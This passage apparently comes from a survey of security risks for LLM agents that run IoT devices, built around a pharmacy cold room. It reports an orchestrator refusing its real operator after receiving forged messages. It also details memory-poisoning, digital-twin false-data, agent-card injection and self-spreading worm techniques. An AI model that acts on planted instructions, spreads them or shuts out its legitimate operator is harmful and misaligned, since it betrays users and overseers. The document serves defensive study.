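MINJA, an attack from the following year, needs no direct access to the memory. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) used only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. For a medical agent, the attacker asks normal questions about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent reasons as if this were true and saves the exchange. The attacker repeats the question, shortening the false claim each time, until the saved question looks ordinary but the saved reasoning still leads to B. When a doctor later asks about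 A, the software retrieves these records as examples for the agent to follow.

Across three agents, the attacker got the false reasoning into memory in 98.2% of attempts and misled the agent on 76.8% of later questions about the victim. But the agents' memories were small. The medical agent started with four records and received 15 attack questions mixed with 50 harmless ones, so the attack accounted for at least a fifth of its memory, a far larger share than in *AgentPoison*.

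### Memories that already hold genuine records

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless questions. On one medical dataset, raising the number from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, but on a shopping agent the rate stayed near 98%. They suggest that the medical questions were short and similar, which made the poisoned records harder to retrieve.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found a much steeper drop. With an empty memory, MINJA succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini. With six legitimate records stored, two of them about the targeted patient, the rate fell to 6.67%. Retrieving ten records instead of three raised it to 38%, because the poisoned records were again among those retrieved.

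This is weaker evidence against MINJA than it looks. The researchers tested one pair of patients and sent only two attack questions before the test, while Dong and colleagues sent 15. They also ranked records by edit distance, the number of characters changed to turn one text into another, which favours genuine records with the same patient number over poisoned ones that contain a second number.

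The newest and most realistic of these tests is *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). An attacker with no account and no access to the memory planted text once, in the result of a tool that the agent called during a normal task. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, then carried on with office work, travel booking, banking and workplace chat. The researchers tried five memory systems and counted how often the agent later did what the attacker wanted.

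The attack affected 9.3% to 46.3% of later tasks, depending on the memory system, when the memory started empty and a second model had optimised the planted text. The next table shows the results when the memory already held about 48 harmless conversations and the agent switched between kinds of work.

| Memory system | Planted text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
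|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti (graph of relations) | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora (facts linked to past sessions) | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Runs averaged about 22 tasks, so a small rate per task still affected many runs. Letta had the highest rate in the tests with optimised text and an empty memory, but the lowest in these runs. Yang and colleagues think its existing memories may have kept the new text out of the part of memory that the agent always sees. A newly installed agent is probably at more risk than one with a year of genuine records.

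The study also distinguishes persistence, where the software retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where the agent acts on that entry and saves the result as a new one. In the tests with optimised text, 37% to 63% of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned text got at least some of it from entries written or altered after the original poisoning. When several entries agree, the attacker's instruction can look like an established rule.

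Whether an attack persists depends on how the agent reads its memory as well as what it stores. HERMES puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. Dash and colleagues tested both agents with the same model. They got false content into HERMES's memory in 66.7% of attempts, and it influenced a later session in 64.7% of those cases. For OpenClaw, the figures were 34.3% and 17.4%. The later question was always related to the planted content, so the content may influence later sessions less often in everyday use.

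Some prominent figures measure only how often an agent saves the planted text. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to plant false memories about a user, and GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of cases. In *MemoryDojo*, four of the five systems stored the planted text almost every time, yet few later tasks went wrong.

None of these experiments used an agent that controls IoT devices. The closest was the driving agent in *AgentPoison*, which reached the attacker's goal in 55% to 60% of cases on recorded data.

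### Who may write to memory?

The simplest remedy is to let less into memory. The agent could save only its own commands and the readings that followed, and leave any changes to saved facts and skills to the pharmacist. This would keep the text of a forged notice out of long-term memory, though false readings could still get in. The agent would also forget useful details from genuine service reports, such as that a new part needs a different defrosting schedule.

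Filtering what the agent saves is less dependable. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on poisoned texts. The best filter caught 84.4% of the texts with obvious signs, such as an order to remember something, but only 42.5% of the texts that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Removing duplicates helps against crude attacks. One earlier attack had to store the same text hundreds of times, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026).

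Sunil and colleagues used a model to help assign each new memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate memories, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with a perfect score, 54 of which were poisoned.

### Provenance and expiry

Provenance is a verifiable record of who produced a piece of data and when. If each memory keeps its provenance, the software can let an emailed claim prompt a phone call to the supplier but never a command to the compressor. This keeps a claim's origin from being lost in summaries, provided that the record also passes to anything the agent later derives from the claim. Like message authentication, provenance doesn't help when an attacker controls the trusted source.

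Assigning a trust level to a memory is harder when the model combines sources. The software would have to give a summary of the pharmacist's notes and one email the email's lower trust level, or keep a separate summary for each source. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking provenance and using source-aware summaries but did not test either.

Expiry removes old entries or gives them less weight. This limits the time in which the right alarm can trigger a planted record, but Dong and colleagues note that an attacker can plant one just before the victim's request. Expiry is even less effective when the attack propagates, because each new entry the agent writes has a new date. Expiry also erases knowledge of rare events. If records last 90 days, the agent loses its record of a yearly fault before the fault recurs.

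### Separate memories and rollback

Giving each user a separate memory stops MINJA unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. It does not stop a forged email to the pharmacist, because that email enters the pharmacist's own memory. A pharmacy chain would also lose the benefit of shared experience, and each new branch would start with an empty memory, which is when poisoning worked best.

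Rollback restores a copy of the memory from before the attack. It removes the attacker's original entry and everything derived from it, including altered skills, but the owner has to know when the attack began. If a pharmacy's agent saves ten records a day and someone discovers the attack 30 days after it began, the pharmacy loses 300 records, most of them probably genuine.

Deleting only the poisoned entries would preserve the rest of the memory, but the owner would have to find every entry derived from them. According to *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, vector databases often only mark an entry as deleted, and removing it requires a resource-intensive clean-up. A log of which memories entered each prompt would help the owner find the derived entries and help the pharmacist identify which past decisions to check.

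## Can a digital twin be turned against the agent that relies on it?

A digital twin, like the agent's memory, holds information about the past that the agent trusts. It stores numbers rather than notes, and every new sensor reading changes those numbers.

### How a twin keeps up with the room

The cold room's twin has a state, which is its current estimate of the temperature and of whether the compressor is running. It also has parameters that describe the room, such as the time τ that sets how slowly the room warms. An equation predicts the temperature from the state and parameters. Synchronisation keeps the twin consistent with the real room.

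1. Each minute, the twin starts from its last estimate and calculates what the temperature should be now.
2. It receives the sensors' readings through the broker.
3. It moves its estimate towards the readings. If it predicted 5.2 °C, the sensors report 5.4 °C and it trusts both equally, the new estimate is 5.3 °C.
4. Every few weeks, software recalibrates the twin by adjusting its parameters until its predictions fit recent data. This is useful because door seals wear out and a full room warms more slowly than an empty one.

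Sevinç and colleagues put the main twin in the cloud and a local copy near the devices. If an attacker delays messages to either one, it shows the room as it was earlier, even if every reading is genuine.

To test a plan, the twin copies its state and runs the copy forward while the real room stays as it is.

### Inputs, parameters and predictions

Suppose a technician asks to switch the compressor off for two hours. The pharmacist has told the agent to allow this only if the room stays below 8 °C. It is 20 °C outside and 5 °C inside, and τ is five hours, as in the earlier sensor example. With the compressor off, the temperature after t hours is

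T(t) = 20 − (20 − T₀) × e^(−t/τ)

where T₀ is the starting temperature. The room would reach 9.9 °C, so the agent should refuse. An attacker can change that answer in three places.

| What the attacker changes | Starting temperature in the twin | τ in the twin | Forecast the agent receives | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 °C | 5 hours | 9.9 °C | Refuse |
| Input data: all readings 3 °C too low | 2 °C | 5 hours | 7.9 °C | Allow |
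| A parameter: τ doubled | 5 °C | 10 hours | 7.7 °C | Allow |
| The prediction, on its way to the agent | 5 °C | 5 hours | 6.0 °C, replacing 9.9 °C | Allow |

Better sensors would help only with the false inputs, because an attacker can change a twin's parameters and leave every reading correct. *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (2022) describes malicious code that alters the simulation parameters in the twins of programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial equipment. *A Survey on Digital Twins* (2023) adds that an attacker could falsify a twin's stored data by interfering with its backups.

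A language model may also have permission to change the parameters. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly run a simulation, check the result and adjust the simulation's parameters. In such a system, a false instruction to the agent could corrupt the twin without any break-in.

If the attacker changes only the prediction the twin returns, the twin's own records stay correct. An investigator could find the change by comparing those records with the prediction in the agent's prompt.

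### Doing harm while following instructions

All three attacks give the agent false information. The agent checks the forecast as the pharmacist asked, finds a figure below 8 °C and lets the technician proceed. If the pharmacist asks why it switched off the compressor, the agent can show her the forecast.

Liu and colleagues at Wuhan University describe the same problem in robots. An attacker who forges an object's position, or a report that the last movement succeeded, can make a robot turn its user's genuine request into a harmful plan. They call the result a "predictive safety illusion", in which the program that checks the plan may have no faults but relies on a false picture of the world. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a confidently wrong model may approve unsafe actions even without an attacker.

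### False readings that agree with each other

Comparing the sensors with one another is an obvious defence, but an attacker can get around it. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved this for power grids, where operators have long made such comparisons, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*.

A grid's control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the missing values from its meters. The standard model is

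z = Hx + e

where z is the list of measurements, x is the list of unknown values, H is a table of numbers that states how each measurement depends on each unknown, and e is the measurement error. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the measurements best, giving more weight to more precise meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W holds the weights. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between what the meters reported and what they would have reported if the estimate were right. If its overall size exceeds a threshold, the software assumes that some measurements are bad.

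Now suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the measurements and chooses a = Hc, where c is any error the attacker wants in the estimate. The new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. If the original measurements passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

In the cold room, x is one temperature and all three sensors measure it directly, so H is a column of three ones. With equal weights, the estimate is the average of the three readings. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds 3 °C to one, two or all of them.

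| Sensors raised by 3 °C | Readings (°C) | Estimate | Residual | Change in residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 | 5.0 °C | 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 | None |
| One | 8.1, 5.0, 4.9 | 6.0 °C | 2.1, −1.0, −1.1 | 2, −1, −1 |
| Two | 8.1, 8.0, 4.9 | 7.0 °C | 1.1, 1.0, −2.1 | 1, 1, −2 |
| All three | 8.1, 8.0, 7.9 | 8.0 °C | 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 | None |

Raising one sensor's reading shifts the estimate by 1 °C and leaves a large residual, while raising all three shifts it by 3 °C and leaves no residual. The agent then cools the room until the sensors read 5 °C, when the true temperature is 2 °C, the lowest the stock can tolerate. Lowering all three readings works the same way and produces the false forecast of 7.9 °C in the earlier table.

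With two false sensors, the check raises an alarm but identifies the wrong sensor. Some older procedures for power grids remove the measurement with the largest residual and recalculate. Here they would discard the only accurate sensor, and the other two would then agree on about 8 °C.

Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge that the attacker has to know H, which grid operators don't normally publish, and has to control the right meters. But in simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling ten was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen value. They used a simplified, linear model of the grid and left more accurate models to later work.

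Anyone can guess H for a cold room, since three thermometers in one room measure the same temperature. That makes the attack easier than on a grid, but the attacker has to change all three readings by the same amount, while a grid attacker can ignore most of the meters. A stolen login to the thermometers' shared broker could be enough to change all three.

### What a prediction over time can reveal

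The residual compares readings taken at the same moment. A twin can also compare them with earlier readings, using the limit on how fast the room can warm. When all three sensors jump from 5 °C to 8 °C within a minute, their readings match each other but differ from the twin's estimate by nearly 3 °C.

A slow drift stays within that limit, which is how the attacker in the earlier sensor example warmed the room to 9 °C while the display stayed at 5 °C. The twin can still detect the drift because it also tracks how long the compressor runs. Suppose the compressor alone would cool the room by 9 °C an hour. At 5 °C, outside heat warms the room by 3 °C an hour, so the compressor has to run for 20 minutes in every hour to hold the temperature steady. At 9 °C, outside heat warms the room by only (20 − 9) ÷ 5 = 2.2 °C an hour, so the compressor runs for about 15 minutes. The twin predicts 20 minutes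 from the displayed temperature, and the difference shows that something is wrong.

Recalibration can remove this evidence. If the software fits the twin to the same false readings, it looks for a value of τ that explains why a room at 5 °C gains only 2.2 °C an hour:

15 ÷ τ = 2.2, so τ ≈ 6.8 hours

The twin now models the room as better insulated. It predicts that the compressor will run for 15 minutes an hour, and the alarm stops.

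These figures are calculated, and measurements from a real room would be less regular. A change in the weather could expose the attack again. At 30 °C outside, the compressor would have to run for 28 minutes an hour, while the recalibrated twin would predict about 24. The owner can also make the attack harder by recalibrating only after someone has checked the sensors against a separate thermometer, and by having a person approve large changes, such as a one-third improvement in insulation, which rarely happens on its own.

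Some attackers may not need to work slowly. Hatami and colleagues warn that generative models can now produce false thermal readings that are consistent with physics and pass standard anomaly detection. An attacker with a good enough model of the cold room could invent a whole day of temperatures that fit the twin.

### Trying an action in the twin first

Engineers also use twins to protect equipment from an agent's mistakes. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a validator that copies the plant's state into a twin, applies the proposed action and runs the twin forward. The validator accepts the action only if the result meets set criteria, such as how long the plant takes to reach a safe state. For slow actions, the paper recommends also comparing the plant's actual behavior with the prediction while the action is under way.

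*Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) replaces the equations with a forecasting model trained on time series. Software translates the language model's proposed action into numbers, and the forecasting model predicts how the readings would change.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated acetone plant in 20 scenarios, each with one or more faults, such as a failed pump. It compared several kinds of check: a second call to the same language model, a fixed set of rules, a twin that simulated the next 30 minutes, and the rules combined with a simulation. The twin looked for an action that would restore normal operation for at least two minutes without breaking a safety limit. If it found none, it chose the best partial remedy, provided that was better than doing nothing.

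Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios shut the plant down, at an assumed cost of $399,000. With three of the four language models, agents whose actions were checked had five to eight shutdowns and recovered $209,000 to $265,000. These ranges cover every kind of check, so they don't isolate the twin's contribution. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 shutdowns with no check, seven with the fixed rules and 15 when it judged its own proposals.

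The twin in these tests was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including the plant's true state at that moment. Vyas and Mercangöz chose this to compare the checks without errors from an inaccurate twin. The results are therefore a best case, because no real twin has perfect information and an attacker would try to make it less accurate.

Even a correct twin can lead the agent to approve a harmful action if its forecast is too short. A 30-minute simulation of the technician's request would show the cold room at 6.4 °C, well within the limit, but two hours without cooling would take it to 9.9 °C. The forecast has to cover the whole action and the time the room needs to recover.

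Instead of rejecting an agent's command, some systems use a predictive safety filter, which changes the command as little as possible to keep the equipment within its limits. *GridAnchor* (2026) points out that such filters treat the state and forecasts they receive as correct. Monitoring the action afterwards has the same weakness if sensors giving false readings supply both the twin's starting state and the data used to check its prediction.

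### Signed Sentinels and twins in a smart home

In *Using Sentinels and Digital Twins to Secure Agentic AI in IoT Systems*, Kumi, Lomotey and Deters (2025) combine a digital twin with small programs called Sentinels. A Sentinel runs alongside the agent and enforces the owner's rules. It is compiled to WebAssembly, a portable program format, and digitally signed so that other software can detect any change to its code. The agent has to justify each step by stating the goal and plan it belongs to, which leaves a record for an auditor.

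The agent controls devices through the twin, which translates the agent's general requests into device commands. The twin also manages locks that expire after a set time. An exclusive lock gives one agent sole use of a device, a shared lock allows several agents at once, and a capacity lock limits agents' total use of a resource such as electric power. If a series of actions fails partway, the system can take further actions to compensate for the completed steps.

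In the cold room, an exclusive lock would keep the supplier's agent from starting a compressor test while the pharmacist's agent was trying to cool the room.

Kumi and colleagues tested the design on a program that manages a home's energy use, balancing cost against comfort. They report that it effectively handled contradictory goals and interference between agents, and that the whole process took less than a second. Both problems can arise even when every agent is honest, and the researchers mention no attack on the twin in their abstract.

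The signature wouldn't help against false readings. A Sentinel with the rule "never switch off the compressor if the forecast exceeds 8 °C" would allow the technician's request after receiving a forecast of 7.9 °C. The agent's justification would also be valid, since the goal, the plan and the step all match. The twin also translates requests into commands, so an attacker who controls it could change the commands as well as the forecasts. The owner would have to protect the twin at least as carefully as the compressor.

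### Few direct experiments

Researchers have rarely given a language-model agent a corrupted twin and measured what the agent does. Liu and colleagues list twice as many defences as attacks that involve a robot's picture of the world. They conclude that researchers use this picture to make safety decisions more often than they study how an attacker could falsify it.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests a language model that answers operators' questions using a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. A separate software layer inserts every number in an answer from the twin's results, so the model can't invent or alter one. This held in all 1,416 runs across four models. Without the layer, the twin's results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of one model's answers.

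The rule guarantees that the operator sees what the twin calculated, which is a good defence against a model that misreports a forecast, but the twin may still have calculated from false data. Two of the 14 adversarial tasks in the tests used corrupted measurements. One used non-numeric values and the other used implausibly extreme ones, so neither tested a plausible false reading, such as 2 °C in a cold room.

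There is more evidence about world models, which learn from data how a scene will change after an action. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) attacked four of them. Attacks using false states worked on all four, and attacks on the predicted effect of an action worked on all but r2Dreamer, whose predictor doesn't receive the observations directly. Against a model called Cosmos 3, the attacks easily made the predictions wrong, but steering them to a chosen outcome was harder. The difference matters in the cold room because a random error might make the agent refuse a safe request, while an attacker who wants to spoil the stock needs a forecast just under 8 °C.

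*BadWorld* (2026) made small changes to the starting image of models that generate video, and the predicted scenes lost their structure or stopped following the user's controls. An operator might notice those failures, but the attack in *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) is harder to spot because the generated scenes still look realistic. That attack alters inputs such as road maps and requires full access to the model. None of these experiments had a language model read the prediction and decide what to do.

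*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested, without a twin, whether an agent would use a stored value in a later tool call after the researchers had corrupted it. Qwen3.5-Plus did so in 49% to 69% of cases at the shortest interval tested, depending on where the value was stored, and in 41% to 63% of cases at an interval of 20 interactions. Agents may trust a twin's forecast at least as much, since it comes from a tool built to be reliable.

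A small laboratory could test this. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), language-model agents controlled the temperature of two heaters, on real hardware and on a digital twin. An experimenter could subtract 3 °C from the readings sent to such a twin and count how often the agent looks for other evidence before acting.

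## How does a compromise spread between agents?

The pharmacy's agent also acts on messages from other agents, and it can't see how they reached their conclusions. For example, the supplier's maintenance agent might tell it that the compressor must stay off until morning. If that is false, an attacker may have sent the message in the supplier's name, or the supplier's agent may have been misled by a forged service bulletin.

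### What a signature proves

The shared-key codes described earlier work well between two programs but less well in a group, because any agent that can check a code can also forge one. A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The sender computes the signature with a private key that it never shares, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone alters the message, the check fails.

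The table shows how a signature check would turn out for a false message about the compressor.

| Origin of the false message | Signature check | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with a stolen broker login uses the supplier's name | Fails | Nothing else needed |
| An attacker resends a genuine message from last week | Passes | A number that the receiver accepts only once |
| An attacker has stolen the supplier's private key | Passes | The supplier finds messages it never sent |
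| An attacker sets up an agent with a similar name and its own key | Passes | A list of approved keys |
| The supplier's agent relied on a forged bulletin | Passes | Evidence from elsewhere, such as the compressor's pressure sensor |

Signing could even make the forged bulletin more dangerous. If the pharmacist tells her agent to follow verified messages from the supplier without asking her, her agent will act on the false message because it really came from the supplier.

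### Agent cards

Agents from different companies need a way to find each other. Google released a protocol for this, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. Under A2A, a company publishes an agent card, a structured text file at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's name, skills, network address and accepted login methods.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, point out that an agent looking for help copies the free text from another agent's card into its prompt before contacting that agent. An attacker can therefore put a false instruction in a card and reach agents that have never exchanged a message with the attacker's agent.

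An impersonator could also copy the supplier's card and change the network address. Someone who alters a card can also remove its login requirement, according to *card signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2. An encrypted connection protects the card only in transit, but a signature still protects it after someone has stored it or passed it on. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) criticised A2A for not making signatures mandatory, and they are still optional in version 1.0.

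A signature is only as reliable as the source of the public key used to check it. The Agentic AI Foundation explains in its guide that the receiver fetches the key from a key set at a web address given with the signature. If the receiver accepts any address, an attacker can sign a false card and supply the matching key. The pharmacy's agent would need to get the supplier's key from a source it already trusts.

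Even a correctly signed card can be misleading. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *A2ABreak* that signing confirms who published a card but not whether the agent has the listed skills. A company could sign a card offering to diagnose faults in medical refrigerators, then collect the pharmacy's data and return an invented diagnosis.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains for real cards and found 310 valid ones. Two people read them all and classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. They judged only the text, so a benign label doesn't mean that the agent behaves well. One card, for a cryptocurrency agent, included an instruction for readers to make that agent their top recommendation.

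The researchers then asked nine language models to pick out the 28 suspicious or malicious cards. GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of them and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, which would make it hard to use for automatic decisions.

The best model did better on attacks that the researchers had added to real cards, catching 97.0% of them and wrongly flagging one of the 60 originals (1.7%). None of these checks would catch a plausible lie about an agent's skills if nothing else in the card contradicts it.

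### Lost and multiplied identities

Lotfi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in A2A's written rules. They used language models to turn the specification into a diagram of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for permitted steps that defeat one of the protocol's security goals. Of the 16 candidates they found, 11 were confirmed on review, four were wrong and one was a duplicate. They did not test attacks on running agents, which may have protections that the specification doesn't require.

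One weakness appears when agents pass work along a chain. Suppose a pharmacy's agent asks a supplier's agent to arrange a repair, and the supplier's agent asks the parts maker's agent. Under A2A, each agent can identify only the agent that contacted it directly. If the parts maker's agent needs a login to the pharmacy's equipment records, its request travels back up the chain without a record of its origin. The pharmacist sees a request that seems to come from her own agent. If she supplies the login, it passes through the supplier's agent, and an attacker who controls that agent can keep the login and reuse it.

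Lotfi and colleagues propose credentials that work only for the intended recipient and a signed token that names the original requester and every agent in the chain. In a formal model of the protocol, the token let agents verify the chain.

Researchers found another weakness in the numbers that identify conversations. A logged-in customer who learns another customer's conversation number can start a task in that conversation. The agent's replies may reveal what the victim discussed earlier, and the attacker's text stays in the history that the agent uses for the victim's later requests. The effect resembles memory poisoning, except that the attacker uses an ordinary account and the protocol's rules allow the attack.

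An attacker can also invent many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who registers thousands of agents with forged cards and outvotes the real ones. If the supplier let nine pharmacies' agents vote on whether a compressor alarm was false, ten invented agents would have a majority. Signatures wouldn't stop this, because the attacker can create a valid key for each invented agent. The supplier could admit only its customers' agents, but the vote can still go wrong if some of those agents are compromised.

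### Four false messages on a home network

Zhan and colleagues at Imperial College London tested false messages on their home-automation system. The orchestrator, which coordinated the other agents, ran on a Mac mini. A second agent ran on an Android phone, and a third on a small computer that relayed commands to the lights and other devices. Each agent used a different model and had its own inbox topic on the MQTT broker. The system also copied messages to a separate topic so a person could follow them through Telegram.

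The researchers checked the records of 100 commands in normal use and found no details missing. They then connected as a malicious program and tried four kinds of illegitimate message.

| Message | Broker's response | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No sender's name | Accepted | Nobody can trace the command |
| Another agent's name | Accepted | The wrong agent gets the blame |
| A copy of an earlier command | Accepted | The command runs again |
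| A message sent straight to a safety-critical topic | Accepted | The command bypasses the agents' own checks |

A malicious program could also write directly to an agent's inbox without sending a copy to the topic the person was watching. Running three different models didn't protect against any of this, because all three agents used the same broker.

The result isn't surprising, since this broker had no extra checks. The attacker also needs access to the broker, which the researchers had kept off the public internet. They suggest that a stolen phone or a malicious add-on could provide that access. The test shows only what the broker accepted. An agent might still refuse a strange order, but a command sent straight to a device wouldn't pass through an agent.

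### Drifting records and lost trust

As mentioned earlier, the agents' copies of their task details also diverged while the system was in use. One agent took part in an experiment over MQTT while its own Telegram session had no record of it.

An attacker could benefit from this failure without having caused it. Suppose the pharmacist cancels a technician's visit and only one of her two agents receives the change. The other still has a valid-looking plan to unlock the door. An attacker who knew about the visit could arrive at the original time and get in without forging anything.

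The researchers later added an agent that keeps the shared record in Git. It receives copies of the messages and notes the time, sender and outcome of each important event. It can't issue commands and has no device passwords. But it builds the record from the same unsigned messages, so if it accepts a forged cancellation, every agent may end up with the same false plan.

In the other failure, the orchestrator refused to obey its real operator after it received the researchers' forged messages. Zhan and colleagues call this "denial-of-service via induced paranoia". The attacker doesn't have to take over any agent or write a convincing message, because obvious forgeries can be enough.

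In the cold room, an attacker could switch the compressor off and then flood the broker with crudely forged messages, so that the agent ignores the pharmacist's order to switch it back on. The researchers saw this kind of refusal in one home system but didn't measure how often it happens or whether other models react the same way. Still, it shows that making an agent more suspicious can lead it to reject real messages when it can't tell them from forged ones.

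### Repairs that nobody has tested on the system

Zhan and colleagues propose three repairs for the broker.

- Signing keys: each agent gets its own key, and the broker checks the signature on every message.
- Replay protection: each message contains a number that works only once.
- Topic permissions: the broker lets each agent publish only to the topics it needs.

They did not build or test any of these on their system. An ordinary MQTT broker would need extra software to check signatures. The receiving agent's software could check them instead, before the text reaches the model. That might also prevent the loss of trust, because the forgeries would never reach the model.

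Topic permissions are useful even when a signature is valid. The cold room's broker could let the supplier's agent write to the pharmacy agent's inbox but not to the compressor or the lock. If the supplier's agent relied on a forged bulletin, its message would still pass all three checks, but it could affect the compressor or the lock only if the pharmacy's agent acted on it.

The agents can also connect to the outside world without going through the broker. In another test, the phone agent silently sent its data to a cloud model when its own model ran out of room, and the broker's messages didn't show the transfer.

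### Robots that share a prompt

An attack can spread between agents that don't exchange messages. *When Prompts Control Robots* tested a system called LLaMAR in a simulated kitchen. A single prompt contained the observations of up to three robots, and GPT-4o-mini used it to choose an action for each robot in turn. The robots had 30 steps to finish a household task, such as putting food in the fridge. The study covers 252 runs, with only five for most combinations of conditions.

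The attacker wanted a robot to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in a microwave. The researchers put the attacker's text either in the task description or in one robot's observations, as if the robot had read it on a notice. They measured the share of the attacker's steps that the robots completed, so attacks that achieved only part of the goal got partial credit.

When the attacker's goal was to make a single robot break two objects, the robot completed 35% of the steps after a plain order and 65% after a false warning that the objects were contaminated. The knife attack, which required four steps in the right order, was harder. When the text was among the observations, the average across three types of wording was 15%, compared with 63% for breaking the objects. In a few runs, the robot completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so checking only whether the user's task was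 finished would have missed the attack.

The next table shows what happened when the researchers put the false warning in one robot's observations and left the others' clean.

| Robots | Model calls | Robot with the planted text | Runs in which a clean robot acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One for both | First in the prompt | 5 of 5; 3 of 5 in a repeat |
| Two | One for both | Second | 0 of 5 |
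| Three | One for all | First | Second robot: 3 of 5; third robot: 3 of 5 |
| Three | One for all | Third | 0 of 5 |
| Two | One each | First | 0 of 5 |
| Three | One each | First | 0 of 5 |

The attack spread only to robots that came after the planted text in the prompt. The researchers attribute this to the model choosing the earlier robots' actions before it reached that text. In the first set of two-robot runs, the clean robot averaged 2.0 harmful moves and the robot with the planted text averaged 0.6. An investigator who looked only at the robots' movements would probably have blamed the clean robot.

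Giving each robot its own model call stopped this, although the robots still shared a planner and a memory. In three of the five two-robot runs, the planner added harmful jobs to the clean robot's list, but the robot ignored them and kept to the user's task.

The researchers then tried 12 new versions of the attack. The last one made the harmful act look like a way to protect the food that the clean robot was moving. It worked in one of five runs, after the robot had finished its real task. In four of the five runs, the robot repeated the false warning in its reasoning, though it mostly still acted correctly. The researchers suggest ending a run as soon as the task is complete and placing agents that read untrusted material last in a shared prompt.

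Five runs are too few to show that separate calls are safe. If the attack spread 30% of the time, all five runs would still be clean about 17% of the time. The robots were also unreliable without an attack, and two of them finished the fridge task in only two of five runs.

LLaMAR can't read text from a camera image, so the researchers inserted the words directly. They call their success rates an upper bound because a real camera would misread some signs, but that bound accounts only for reading errors. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and the system had no safety filters, so newer systems may resist better. Text tailored by an attacker may also succeed more often than the standard wording did.

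The results also provide little evidence about agents that each have their own model and communicate by message. In a pharmacy chain, the closest match to the tested setup would be one model that manages several cold rooms from a single prompt. A forged label in the first room could affect the compressor in the third.

### When does an attack keep spreading?

Attack text can also make an agent pass it on. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), Morris II (2024) showed that self-copying prompts can spread through AI applications, and a later attack, Prompt Infection, spread directly from one language model to another. These attacks copy only text and run on the victims' own models, unlike the AI worm that Anthropic warned about.

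*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that also persists across sessions. A message gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its own configuration file, which the software loads at the start of every session. The agent then includes the instructions in messages to other agents. If a recipient doesn't accept them at first, the infected agent continues the conversation for several turns.

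A simple calculation borrowed from epidemiology shows when such an attack would grow. If each misled agent contacts c others, and each of those accepts the false message with probability p, the expected number of new cases is

R = c × p

With four contacts and a probability of 0.2, R is 0.8. Each round of infections is then smaller than the last on average, and the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. With a probability of 0.4, R is 1.6, and the fifth round would add about 10 new cases, bringing the total to about 26. Rounds grow on average when R is above 1, which for four contacts means a probability above 0.25.

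These figures assume that every agent has the same number of contacts, that none of the contacts has already received the message, and that each one decides independently. They also assume that each misled agent passes the message on once and that nobody intervenes. In a small group, the attack soon runs out of new agents. Even when R is 1.6, the attack dies out by chance about 23% of the time, usually because the first few agents refuse it.

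If one agent accepts the message, others that run the same model probably will too, so an attack with an average of 0.8 new cases may compromise every agent in one group and none in another. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each contact receives three different versions of the message and has an independent 20% chance of accepting each one, it has a 49% chance of accepting at least one, and R rises from 0.8 to almost 2.

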